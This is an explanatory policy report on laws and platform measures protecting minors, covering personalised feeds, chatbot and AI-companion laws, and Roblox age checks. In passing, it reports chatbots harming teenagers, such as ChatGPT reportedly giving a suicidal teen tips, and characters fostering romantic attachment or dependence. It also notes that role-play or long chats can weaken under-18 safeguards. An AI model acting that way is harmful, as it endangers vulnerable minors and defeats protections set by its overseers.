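Meta, TikTok and YouTube described how their feeds work when they challenged California's law. According to the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, all three start with a pool of posts and remove those that break the platform's rules. Models then use a person's history to predict how she will respond to each remaining post. Meta's models, for example, estimate the probability that she will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end. A formula combines the predictions into one score, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts first.

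In this invented example, the score is the chance of finishing the video, plus three times the chance of a like, plus five times the chance of a comment:

| Video | Finish | Like | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme diet tips | 80% | 10% | 4% | 1.30 |
| School comedy | 60% | 12% | 1% | 1.01 |
| Football clip | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0.50 |

The feed shows a diet video first because the user lingered on similar ones last week. The ranking formula doesn't measure whether the video is good for her. If she finishes it, the predictions for other diet videos rise.

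Users can shape their feed just by watching videos. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an earlier audit in which watching a video had as much influence as liking it, though following an account had the most. Research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) found that TikTok often amplified a user's interests within 200 recommendations, which is little more than two days of viewing for the median user, who watches about 90 videos a day. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real users' data in which TikTok delivered personalised content only 30% to 50% of the time.

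A non-personalised feed does not use these predictions. It might show posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, or show everyone the same popular videos. The diet video would then appear only if she follows its creator or if it is popular among all users. The platform can still remove posts that break its rules and filter by age.

### New York and California

Both states restrict what they call "addictive feeds". California defines these as feeds of user-created or user-shared posts that the platform selects or orders using information about the user or the user's device. The law exempts search results, private messages and posts from creators the user has expressly asked to see. A platform may not give a minor such a feed without a parent's verified consent.

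Parents in California can also limit a child's time on a personalised feed, with a default limit of one hour a day. They can also set the child's default feed to one that uses no information about the child except age.

Under New York's similar SAFE for Kids Act, minors will by default see only posts from accounts they follow or select, in a set order such as newest first, and platforms could pay up to $5,000 per violation, according to Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act*. The law also bars notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* explains that the act applies only to platforms where monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time on personalised feeds, measured over any six-month period.

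Conventus Law's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* notes that the definition could cover some games. A social game in which players spend a third of their time scrolling through other players' creations would meet the threshold, but one where they spend nearly all their time playing probably would not.

Both definitions refer to media that users create or share. A feed of AI-generated videos that users have posted would therefore count, but a stream that the platform's own model generates for one viewer might not. This gap could become important as generated video gets cheaper.

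California's law has been in court since it passed. On 5 August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the feed rules for Meta, TikTok and YouTube. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported in October that the state was defending the rules before a federal appeals court.

### The UK's default

The UK code covers more kinds of profiling than either state law, and users aged 13 and over can turn it on themselves. A company can have profiling on by default only if it shows a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. The ICO's narrow examples include identifying a disabled child who always needs subtitles, and choosing news stories if the company has editorial control over what the child sees.

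Companies must also offer a separate setting for each purpose. A minor can then accept video recommendations based on her history without accepting targeted adverts. A single switch for "providing a personalised service" would be too vague.

The ICO applies the "core service" exemption to profiling only if nothing would be left to use with profiling turned off. A platform that already offers a chronological feed elsewhere would struggle to claim the exemption for a personalised feed.

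Under the code's strictest rule on feeds, a company that can't keep harmful material out of its recommendations must not profile children to recommend content, and must prevent them from turning that profiling on. A company that recommends posts based on a child's history is responsible for what it recommends, even if another user made the post.

### Advertising in the EU and the United States

The EU ban is simpler than the UK default because nobody can consent to an exception. But *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026) explains that the ban covers only adverts that a platform is paid to promote. It applies if a makeup brand pays TikTok to show a video, but not if the brand pays an influencer to post the same video.

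Lawyers also disagree about whether a platform is profiling a teenager when it uses an interest she volunteered, for example by ticking "beauty" at sign-up. Solarova and colleagues argue that it is, because the legal definition depends on what a company does with data, regardless of where the data came from. Their reading seems better, because otherwise a platform could avoid the ban with a short questionnaire.

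In the United States, the FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025. Parents can now let a service use a child's data without letting it share the data with other companies, unless sharing is integral to the service. The FTC said sharing for advertising or training AI is not integral. Companies also may not keep children's data indefinitely.

The amended rule does little to limit personalised feeds. A company may use an identifier such as a cookie to personalise content without a parent's consent, as long as it doesn't use the identifier for behavioural advertising or to build a profile of the child. The FTC proposed limits on using children's data to prompt them to return to a service, but it left these limits out of the final version.

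California's design code would have restricted companies' use of minors' data more broadly. In March 2026, an appeals court kept those restrictions blocked because it found them probably too vague, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026).

### Finding minors without collecting more data

A company that must not profile minors first has to know which of its users are minors, and a profile is often its best evidence of a user's age. The UK code therefore exempts profiling for age assurance from its rule that profiling be off by default.

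Lueks and colleagues point out that Article 28(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to determine users' ages, so a platform can rely on the data it already has. The ban on targeted advertising to minors therefore applies to a 15-year-old who gave her real birth date, but if she claimed to be 19 and the platform has no other evidence of her age, it can keep targeting adverts at her.

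The act is less clear about platforms that already run an age model for other reasons. It does not specify whether an 82% probability, as in the earlier example of behavioural signals, amounts to "reasonable certainty". A cautious platform could stop targeting adverts at anyone whose age is in doubt. It would need no new data to do this, but it would lose revenue.

The EU approach protects the privacy of people who have given no reason to doubt their age, but it misses many minors who lie about theirs. The European Commission's guidelines, however, encourage age checks where risks are high. Lueks and colleagues conclude that age checks are recommended for platforms, and perhaps politically expected, but not strictly required.

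New York and California put more emphasis on identifying minors. Until 1 January 2027, California's feed rules apply only if a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From then on, platforms must follow state regulations on assessing users' ages. New York will require platforms to offer at least one method that needs no government ID, and to have every method certified each year. Platforms there will also have to keep a record of every user who attempts a check, including adults, for at least five years. The record must show which method worked, when the check took place and what age status resulted.

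A 2024 study cited in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* found that the online services it examined, including social media and games, handled minors' data the same way as adults' even when they knew the users' ages.

### Adverts on TikTok

To test the EU ban, Solarova and colleagues ran automated accounts on TikTok in Germany for ten days in December 2025. They analysed three pairs, each with one account aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same sex and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). Each account watched, liked and bookmarked videos on its topic and skipped the rest. An AI model then identified the promotional videos and sorted them by type and topic.

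| | Minors' accounts | Adults' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shown | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Adverts TikTok received money to promote | 28 (1.2%) | 515 (11.0%) |
| Other promotional videos | 237 (9.9%) | 566 (12.0%) |
| Other promotional videos that matched the account's interest | 91.6% | 79.5% |

TikTok clearly showed minors fewer formal adverts. The researchers found no consistent sign that it targeted those adverts by interest, though 28 adverts are too few to rule it out. The other promotional videos closely matched the minors' interests. For the minor interested in beauty, 92% of these videos were about beauty, compared with 6% for the other two minors. Creators had labelled only 14 of these 237 videos as promotional.

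The researchers emphasise that this matching was five to eight times as strong as for adults' formal adverts, but that comparison mixes two kinds of video. For unpaid promotion alone, matching was only somewhat stronger for minors than for adults. The likely explanation is that TikTok's recommender treats a promotional makeup video like any other makeup video, and these accounts liked every makeup video they saw. The audit therefore shows that a ban on targeted adverts misses most promotion if the feed remains personalised, but not that TikTok singles out minors for hidden advertising.

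Solarova and colleagues want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose and to make platforms find and label undisclosed promotion. Detection looks technically feasible, since their small model classified about 90% of a hand-checked sample correctly. But with an error rate of about 10%, it would misclassify many ordinary videos on a platform of TikTok's size.

All the minors' TikTok accounts were registered with an age under 18. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 would presumably also get the adults' adverts.

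### Harmful videos in minors' feeds

Setting an account's age to 13 doesn't reliably produce a safer feed. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) created accounts with ages set to 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and judged 3,000 videos by hand. The younger accounts encountered harmful videos more often and sooner, whether scrolling or searching. On YouTube, 15% of the videos shown to the 13-year-old accounts during scrolling were harmful, compared with 8% for the 18-year-old accounts. The first harmful video appeared after about three minutes on average.

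One possible reason is that the recommender responds to a declared age of 13 by showing videos popular with young teenagers, such as dangerous stunts. The study can't confirm this because its data covered only what the platforms showed.

For a larger audit, *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated teenagers' accounts on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and its rival Kwai. They collected 186,727 videos over six months. Some accounts had no history, while others had first liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos and followed 30 to 50 creators. The researchers classed 6.11% of the videos as potentially harmful to teenagers, and more than half of those as sexual exploitation imagery of minors.

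The 6.11% figure may be too high. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless videos in a test set where half the videos were harmful. In a real feed, harmless videos greatly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If 6.11% is the share the classifier flagged, and its error rates were the same on real feeds, the true share of harmful videos would be about 3%.

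The study's comparisons are more useful. An account's age and gender made little difference to its exposure to harmful videos. A regulatory crackdown in 2025 reduced the share of harmful videos by more than 75%. Viewing the comments on harmful videos increased harmful recommendations by 50% within 24 hours. Both platforms have a Youth Mode that teenagers can choose to use, and it blocked every harmful video in the tests. But only 30% to 41% of the 683 adolescents the researchers surveyed used it. Those who didn't mostly found it unnecessary or too restrictive.

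*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that earlier audit results were hard to reproduce and stayed valid only for a short time, so any audit's findings may no longer describe the platform a year later.

### Is a non-personalised feed safer?

There is fairly good evidence that personalisation can make a feed worse. Eltaher and colleagues cite a TikTok experiment in which the likelihood of seeing misogynistic content rose fourfold within five days. They also cite an Amnesty International test that used accounts posing as 13-year-olds interested in mental health. Within five to six hours, nearly half the videos the accounts were shown were potentially harmful. A feed that ignored their viewing history could not have adapted to their interest in this way.

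Removing personalisation would not necessarily make every minor safer. A new account that only scrolls gives a recommender little information, yet YouTube's feed for such accounts at age 13 still contained many harmful videos. A list of popular videos could have the same problem. The suitability of a feed of followed accounts depends on whom the teenager follows, and a boy who follows several misogynistic influencers would see all their posts.

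Personalised feeds can also protect children. Research cited in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* found that platforms such as TikTok and YouTube recommend more child-directed content to users who behave like children. This could help a nine-year-old who gave a false birth date, but not if the feed ignored her behaviour.

The platforms made a related argument in the California case, that the feed rules would make it harder for them to show age-appropriate content. The argument is weak for minors who give their real age. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the law appears to exempt feeds based on signals that a user is a minor, and the law does not regulate content moderation.

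The number of unsuitable videos a minor sees also depends on how much she watches. If 8% of the videos in a chronological feed are unsuitable and a teenager watches 50, she sees four unsuitable videos. If 5% are unsuitable in a personalised feed but she watches 100, she sees five. Audits that report only percentages miss the effect of watching fewer videos, which may be the main benefit of a less absorbing feed.

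A direct test of whether switching off personalisation helps would compare matched minors' accounts on the same platform, with personalisation on for half and off for the rest. Existing experiments vary other things. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), for example, uses data from simulated users who differed in age, sex, race and mental health. Without a direct test, the most reasonable guess is that switching off personalisation helps most when a teenager's history would lead the feed to recommend harmful content. For other teenagers, moderation and age filters probably matter more.

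### What a chatbot remembers

A chatbot's memory is usually separate from the language model. Software saves past conversations or short notes about the user, picks out what seems relevant to a new message, and adds it to the text the model receives. A company can therefore turn memory off without retraining the model. But a setting that stops the chatbot from using old conversations doesn't necessarily delete them.

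There is very little public evidence on how chatbot memory affects teenagers. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* cites research that found chatbots behaved in especially risky ways when young teens relied on them emotionally, but that research doesn't show how much memory contributes. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar teenagers who use the same chatbot with and without memory over several months.

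OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 that let a parent switch off memory on a teenager's linked account. This protects only teenagers whose parents have linked the accounts and turned memory off.

The feed laws in New York and California don't appear to cover chatbot memory, because a chatbot's private reply is not a feed of other users' posts. The UK code's profiling rules do apply when a service uses stored conversations to predict a minor's interests, health or behaviour. Saving a conversation so that the user can reread it probably isn't profiling, though the code's limits on data collection still apply.

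Turning memory off also creates a safety risk, because the chatbot loses any record that a user said last week that she was 13 or was thinking of hurting herself. A company could keep a separate safety record that the chatbot can't use for ordinary conversation. But the company would then hold some of a teenager's most sensitive statements after telling her that memory was off, so it would need to explain this clearly and set a date for deletion.

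## What rules govern chatbots and AI companions that minors use?

In the United States, most rules written for chatbots that minors use are state laws. They typically require companies to remind users that the chatbot isn't human, refer anyone who talks of suicide to a crisis line, and keep sexual conversation away from minors. California and New York go further and, from 2027, will require companies to establish a user's age or withhold certain features and behaviours from that user. Other countries rely more on general rules about data or online safety. There is little public evidence on how well under-18 modes work once switched on.

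### Why an age rating isn't enough

Nobody can rate a chatbot's replies in advance, and the harm may come from a pattern of replies rather than any single one. One "I missed you today" is harmless, and a moderator who read it would approve it. But if a character greets a lonely 15-year-old that way every night for two months, she may start to feel guilty about logging off.

The rules for chatbots cover behaviour over time as well as content. They restrict how a chatbot presents itself, what it remembers, how long a session lasts, and whether it encourages the user to come back.

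### The layers of an under-18 mode

An under-18 mode is usually the same product with several protections added:

| Layer | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Age signal | Puts the user in the minors' version | A false birth date leaves a minor in the adult version |
| Training and instructions | Developers train the model to refuse some requests, or add hidden text to each chat that sets limits for minors | Role-play or a very long chat can weaken the limits |
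| Filters | Separate models check the user's message and the draft reply | They miss hints and slang, or block a sensible health question |
| Limits on time and memory | Software ends the session and withholds past chats | The user moves to another company's chatbot |
| Crisis referral | Software detects talk of suicide and shows a helpline | It misses indirect statements, or reacts to song lyrics |
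| Parental controls and alerts | A parent changes settings or receives a warning | The parent never links the account, or is part of the problem |

Small failure rates add up over many messages. Suppose the model handles 95% of risky messages well, and a filter catches 80% of the bad replies that remain. One risky message in 100 then gets a bad reply, and a teenager who sends 50 such messages has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of receiving at least one. This assumes failures are independent, but they probably cluster, because a role-play that gets past the model may also get past the filter.

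The other protections for minors depend on first identifying which users are minors. OpenAI's age prediction reportedly missed about 12% of minors, and the filters in the minors' version don't protect teenagers who aren't placed in it.

### California's first law

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses adapted to the user, can meet the user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). A general-purpose chatbot can meet this definition even if nobody markets it as a friend. The law exempts customer service bots, some voice assistants, and video game characters that can discuss only the game.

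Companies must have a protocol for suicidal users of any age. Only when a company knows that a user is a minor must it also disclose that the user is talking to AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. As with COPPA, a company can avoid these additional duties by not learning its users' ages.

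A stricter bill, AB 1064, reached Governor Gavin Newsom at about the same time. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. According to California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), Newsom vetoed it because he was concerned that it could amount to a complete ban for minors. The concern was reasonable because a language model can produce an almost unlimited range of replies, and no company can prove that its model cannot produce a harmful one.

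OpenAI and Common Sense Media then worked on a ballot initiative but dropped it in favour of legislation. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the next bill, SB 1119, as building on their framework.

### Adam's Law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. OpenAI supported the bill.

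The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer waits for the company to learn that a user is a minor. Companies must either determine each user's age or apply the minors' protections to everyone. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for minors:

- The chatbot doesn't use past conversations in new ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A continuous session lasts at most one hour.
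- Total use is at most two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay as they are if no parent has linked an account. They are much firmer than the defaults in the UK's Children's Code, most of which minors can change themselves. But the daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a teenager who uses three companies' chatbots could spend six hours a day on them. The law also doesn't specify how long a break must be before a new session can start.

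The memory rule has exceptions. A company can still keep information it needs for a child's safety, which allows the kind of separate safety record discussed earlier. Users aged 16 and 17 can reopen old conversations, provided the company doesn't use stored chats to build a lasting profile of them. Because memory can weaken a chatbot's safeguards, the law requires controls against this before a company gives 16- and 17-year-olds memory by default. For example, the company could prevent the chatbot from returning to risky topics or limit the length of conversations.

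Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. Some are familiar, such as encouraging self-harm or producing sexual material. Others are aimed at attachment:

- simulating romantic interest in the child;
- presenting the chatbot as conscious or capable of emotion;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- discouraging breaks;
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going;
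- praising the child out of proportion to the context;
- encouraging the child to hide their use of it.

It will be easy to test whether a chatbot calls itself conscious. Excessive praise is much harder to measure because a nervous 12-year-old and a confident 17-year-old may need different amounts of encouragement. The rule on emotional support is also hard to apply, because a good reply to a distressed teenager should be warm enough that she keeps talking and should also direct her to someone who can help.

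#### What happens in a crisis

The text requires a company to respond to a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by alerting a parent whose account is linked to the child's, making it easy for the child to reach a crisis line, or both. The company can't alert the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, and if it does alert the parent, it must also tell the child. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text lets them choose the crisis-line option instead.

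The company has a stronger duty if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. It must then notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could later be evidence in a lawsuit against the company.

#### Two oddities in the age check

Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the method of establishing age depends on whether a user reaches the chatbot through an app or a website. In an app, the company relies mainly on the age signal from the phone's operating system. On a website, where there may be no such signal, it must follow the standard in California's social media law. Draft regulations under that law accept face estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but reject self-declaration.

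The phone's signal is only a declared age, so a 15-year-old who gave her phone a false birth date can pass as an adult in the app. If she opens the same chatbot in a browser, however, the company can't accept the age she declares.

Protecting everyone would also involve some age checks. A company that chooses this option must keep the four defaults on until it has actual knowledge that a user is not a child. Adults would start with chatbot memory off and a two-hour daily limit, and would have to prove their age to lift these restrictions. Few companies with many adult customers are likely to choose this option.

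The timetable also appears to leave a gap. SB 243's three duties toward known minors end when Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but their replacements don't start until 1 July. The suicide protocol remains in force throughout.

### New York and other states

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the law covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This is broader than California's definition, which requires that the system be capable of meeting social needs. The New York law exempts chatbots offered only for customer service, productivity, research or technical help if they can't respond on other topics, so a homework helper that will also chat about a break-up would probably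 be covered.

New York bars companies from offering twelve categories of "unsafe" chatbot features to minors, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. These include posing as a human, encouraging self-harm and lewd conversation (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Companies must offer several ways to check age, including one that needs no government ID, and delete the age data afterwards. A court could order a company to shut down a chatbot or destroy data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

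| | California SB 243 | California Adam's Law | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | The same, with a few more exemptions | Almost any that can converse on open topics |
| When age matters | Once the company knows that a user is a minor | From the start, unless everyone gets the protections | Before a user gets any listed feature |
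| Main limits for minors | Sexually explicit images and encouragement | 14 behaviours, plus limits on memory, time and notifications | Twelve categories of features |
| Penalties | Injured users can claim at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children can sue | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Start | January 2026 | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 |

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that all of them require reminders that the user is talking to AI and referrals to crisis services for suicidal users. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them every three hours.

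The states also differ on when protections for minors apply. Some require an age check first, some apply protections only when a company knows or should reasonably believe that the user is a minor, and others apply certain restrictions to everyone. Colorado requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, according to Eichen and Leong.

Several states also regulate emotional attachment to chatbots. Oregon bars chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, and Washington requires companies to look for signs of eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts (MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's law lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation (Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026), so a single design flaw that affects many users could be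 expensive.

How much these laws achieve may depend on their exemptions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get state rules written to exclude some of their main products. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would not protect a teenager who uses a general chatbot as a companion.

### Proposals in Congress

The best-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. That version would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age.

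Other bills would instead require changes to the chatbots. The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental tools (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

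In August, a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals, some of which deal with chatbots. The proposals will probably clash with the package the House has already passed, which several senators consider "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Levy notes that President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so companies may also face some uncertainty about the state laws.

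### New Mexico's order against Meta

New Mexico restricted Meta's chatbots through the courts. In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August, a judge added $567 million after ruling that the company had created a public nuisance. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the protections won in court include a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

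Meta's later settlement with 51 other attorneys general contains no such ban. Torrez has been drafting a state law on chatbots. A court order can come faster than legislation and be tailored to one company's conduct, but this order binds only Meta, so a teenager in Santa Fe can find similar romantic characters on another company's app. More cases may follow, since eight states sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to children and deception of adults.

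### Rules outside the United States

The EU guidelines' advice on chatbots doesn't cover a stand-alone chatbot whose replies only the user can see, but the proposed Kids Act would extend age checks to AI services.

In Britain, the Children's Code limits what a chatbot company may do with a minor's data. The Online Safety Act was designed mainly for users' posts and search results, which leaves some private chatbots outside its main duties. The government has been looking to close such gaps. In *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, the 5Rights Foundation argues that enforcing the existing code would help, because it restricts the profiling that lets a chatbot manipulate a child or encourage dependence. The foundation also points out that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has not confirmed any service as fully compliant. However, data rules can't prevent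 every harm, since a chatbot character can flirt with a 14-year-old without storing anything about her.

Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion services to keep minors away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm. The first draft of China's rules for human-like AI, from December 2025, gave families a larger role. It required services to get a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and to switch users they suspected of being under 18 to a minors' mode.

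#### A voluntary code for AI

The most detailed guidance for developers is a voluntary code, the 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code*, published in March 2025. It sets nine criteria for AI systems that affect children. For example, a system should be safe, fair, reliable and appropriate to a child's stage of development, and should offer redress when something goes wrong. The code also covers the life cycle of a system, from the developer's intentions and choice of data to deployment and monitoring.

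The code's last stage covers retiring a system, which most chatbot laws overlook. A child who has talked to the same character every day for a year may experience its removal as a loss, not just an inconvenience as with an ordinary app. A company that follows the code has to plan for this before it launches the character.

### What three companies changed

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made the biggest change. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit their daily chat time until then. Minors could still use some of its other creative tools.

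Meta announced in January 2026 that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. Its general assistant remained available to them.

OpenAI continued to serve teenagers but changed its product. In September 2025 it added parental controls, which include the memory switch, quiet hours, and alerts when its systems detect possible signs of acute distress. It later introduced age prediction and the teen version. The companies responded differently partly because they sell different products. A general chatbot can still help with schoolwork such as chemistry after these changes, but a service built around characters has little to offer without the relationship.

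### What tests can show

The two audits described earlier provide more evidence about the age signal than about the other layers. Neither reached a teen version, so neither measured how often an under-18 mode fails when it is switched on.

To measure how well a chatbot's teen mode works, testers would register accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and send the same prompts to those accounts and to adult accounts. They would need to repeat the prompts many times because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a teen mode fails on 1% of risky prompts, a tester who tries 100 has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. It takes about 300 prompts without a failure to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%. Testers should also include long conversations and count how often the mode refuses harmless questions.

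Adam's Law will produce some of this evidence, but slowly. Companies must have an independent audit by 2029 and another every two years after that. The full reports are confidential, and the public will see only a high-level summary, which doesn't have to include failure rates. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers many of the smaller companion apps, where attachment is most likely.

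### Ban companions or adapt them?

Opponents of bans argue that minors would lose useful tools. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the US think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms to bans, and regards age verification as an ineffective approach carried over from social media. The argument about losing useful tools is persuasive for chatbots that help with homework, languages or coding. It is less persuasive for companions, because there is very little evidence on whether a relationship with a chatbot helps teenagers over months or years.

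Banning minors from AI companions has the same weakness as giving them an adapted version, since both depend on identifying the minors. Suppose 1,000 minors try to use a companion service and its age check misses 12% of them. Under either policy, 120 get the adult version. The other 880 get a protected chatbot with an adapted version and no chatbot under a ban. If a quarter of the 880 evade the ban or move to an app with no protections, the number of unprotected minors rises from 120 to 340, while 660 stop using companions. The ban is better only if the benefit to the 660 outweighs the extra harm to the 220.

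Nobody knows what proportion of minors who lose access to an AI companion switch to another. In Australia, children's use of AI companions did not change significantly after the minimum age for social media took effect, but they had lost access to social media, not to a companion. A teenager who loses a character she is attached to has a stronger reason to look for a replacement.

Adam's Law may encourage companies to ban minors, though it doesn't require them to. Eichen and Leong explain that a company that identifies and excludes minors only has to meet the age-check requirement and publish how it does so. It avoids the time limits, the list of forbidden behaviours and the audits. For a small company, excluding minors will often be cheaper, even if its age check is poor.

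The case for excluding minors is strongest for characters designed for romance, because a version adapted for minors would have little purpose. It is much weaker for general chatbots, but these can also play a boyfriend or a best friend if a user asks, and a ban on products sold as companions would not cover that use. Rules about how chatbots behave, like those in California and New York, can cover both kinds of product, though they are harder to enforce than a ban.

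## How have game platforms applied age checks and limits on AI?

Roblox has gone further than other large game platforms by requiring a face or identity check before anyone can chat. About half of its daily users had completed one by the end of March 2026. The check makes it harder for adults to chat with children they don't know, but Australian testers found that adults could still reach children by other routes. There is little public evidence on how often the check puts people in the wrong age band. Limits on AI inside games are less developed, and an age rating fixed at release is a poor guide to what an AI character will say.

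### Who can chat with whom on Roblox

On Roblox, users play games that other users have built. Its minimum age is 5, so it can't ban children under 13 as most social platforms do. To chat, players must let software from the vendor Persona estimate their age from their face. Players aged 13 or over can use an identity document instead (Roblox, 2025). According to Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026), the requirement started in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in early December 2025 and expanded worldwide in January 2026.

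The result places each player in one of six bands, which Roblox's *About Facial Age Estimation* lists as under 9, 9 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, 18 to 20, and 21 or over. By default, players can chat with their own band and the ones directly above and below it. In a 2026 response to the UK regulator Ofcom, Roblox set out the limits in more detail:

| Player's age band | Can chat with | Main default settings |
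|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | Under-13s | Chat off until a parent allows it; no voice chat |
| 9 to 12 | Under-16s | Group chat in games on, one-to-one chat off; no voice chat |
| 13 to 15 | Ages 9 to 17 | Text and voice chat on in games |
| 16 to 17 | Ages 13 to 24 | Text and voice chat on in games |
| 18 or over | Ages 16 and over | Text and voice chat on in games |

The system is therefore designed to separate adults from under-16s, not from all minors. The upper limit of 24 for 16- and 17-year-olds doesn't match the published bands, which divide adults at 21.

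Players can chat outside these limits with "trusted friends", whom Roblox describes as people the player knows. This lets a 10-year-old talk to her father, but it also gives an adult stranger a reason to try to become a trusted friend. Parents approve trusted friends for children under 13.

### A restricted version for unchecked users

In June 2026, Roblox added Kids accounts for ages 5 to 8 and Select accounts for ages 9 to 15, while older users keep the standard version. Roblox (2026) explains that an unchecked user's declared age still determines their starting account, but anyone who declares an age of 9 or over gets at most a Select account with chat turned off. A 30-year-old who refuses a face scan can therefore play only games approved for a 15-year-old.

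This is close to the UK Children's Code option of protecting everyone unless a company knows their age. The adult version requires an age check, so a 12-year-old can't get it by typing a false birth date.

Games must also pass extra tests to appear in these accounts. In its April plan, Roblox (2026) described three steps:

1. The developer verifies their identity, secures their account and pays for a subscription. By launch, Roblox also accepted a refundable fee.
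2. Roblox watches how users aged 16 and over play the game and reviews their reports, so older players in effect test games for younger ones.
3. Roblox gives the game a maturity label. Kids accounts allow "Minimal" and "Mild" games, and Select accounts also allow "Moderate" ones.

By default, neither account type includes social hangouts, free-form drawing games or games about sensitive issues. Parents can approve individual games that the account excludes.

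### A child among adults, or an adult among children

If the software mistakes a 12-year-old for a 19-year-old, she can talk to strangers aged 16 and over, by voice as well as text, and play games that Roblox keeps from under-16s, but she can no longer chat with most of her classmates. This could do her serious harm, but the mistake exposes only one child, and a predator can't tell from her age band that she is a child. Being unable to chat with her friends also gives her a reason to get the mistake corrected.

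If the software mistakes a 30-year-old man for a 12-year-old, he can chat with players aged 9 to 15 and with younger children whose parents have turned chat on. The children have reason to believe he is about their age because the platform has checked, and he won't report the mistake if he wants to keep chatting with them.

Placing an adult in a children's age band can expose more children than placing a child in an adult band. Ten misplaced children means 10 children exposed, but 10 misplaced adults who each contact 30 different children in a month expose 300. Most adults whom the software misjudges by accident mean no harm and will probably be annoyed. Dangerous adults are more likely to enter a children's band deliberately, for instance by having a child take the face check. Accuracy tests don't count these cases as errors because the software estimates the child's age correctly.

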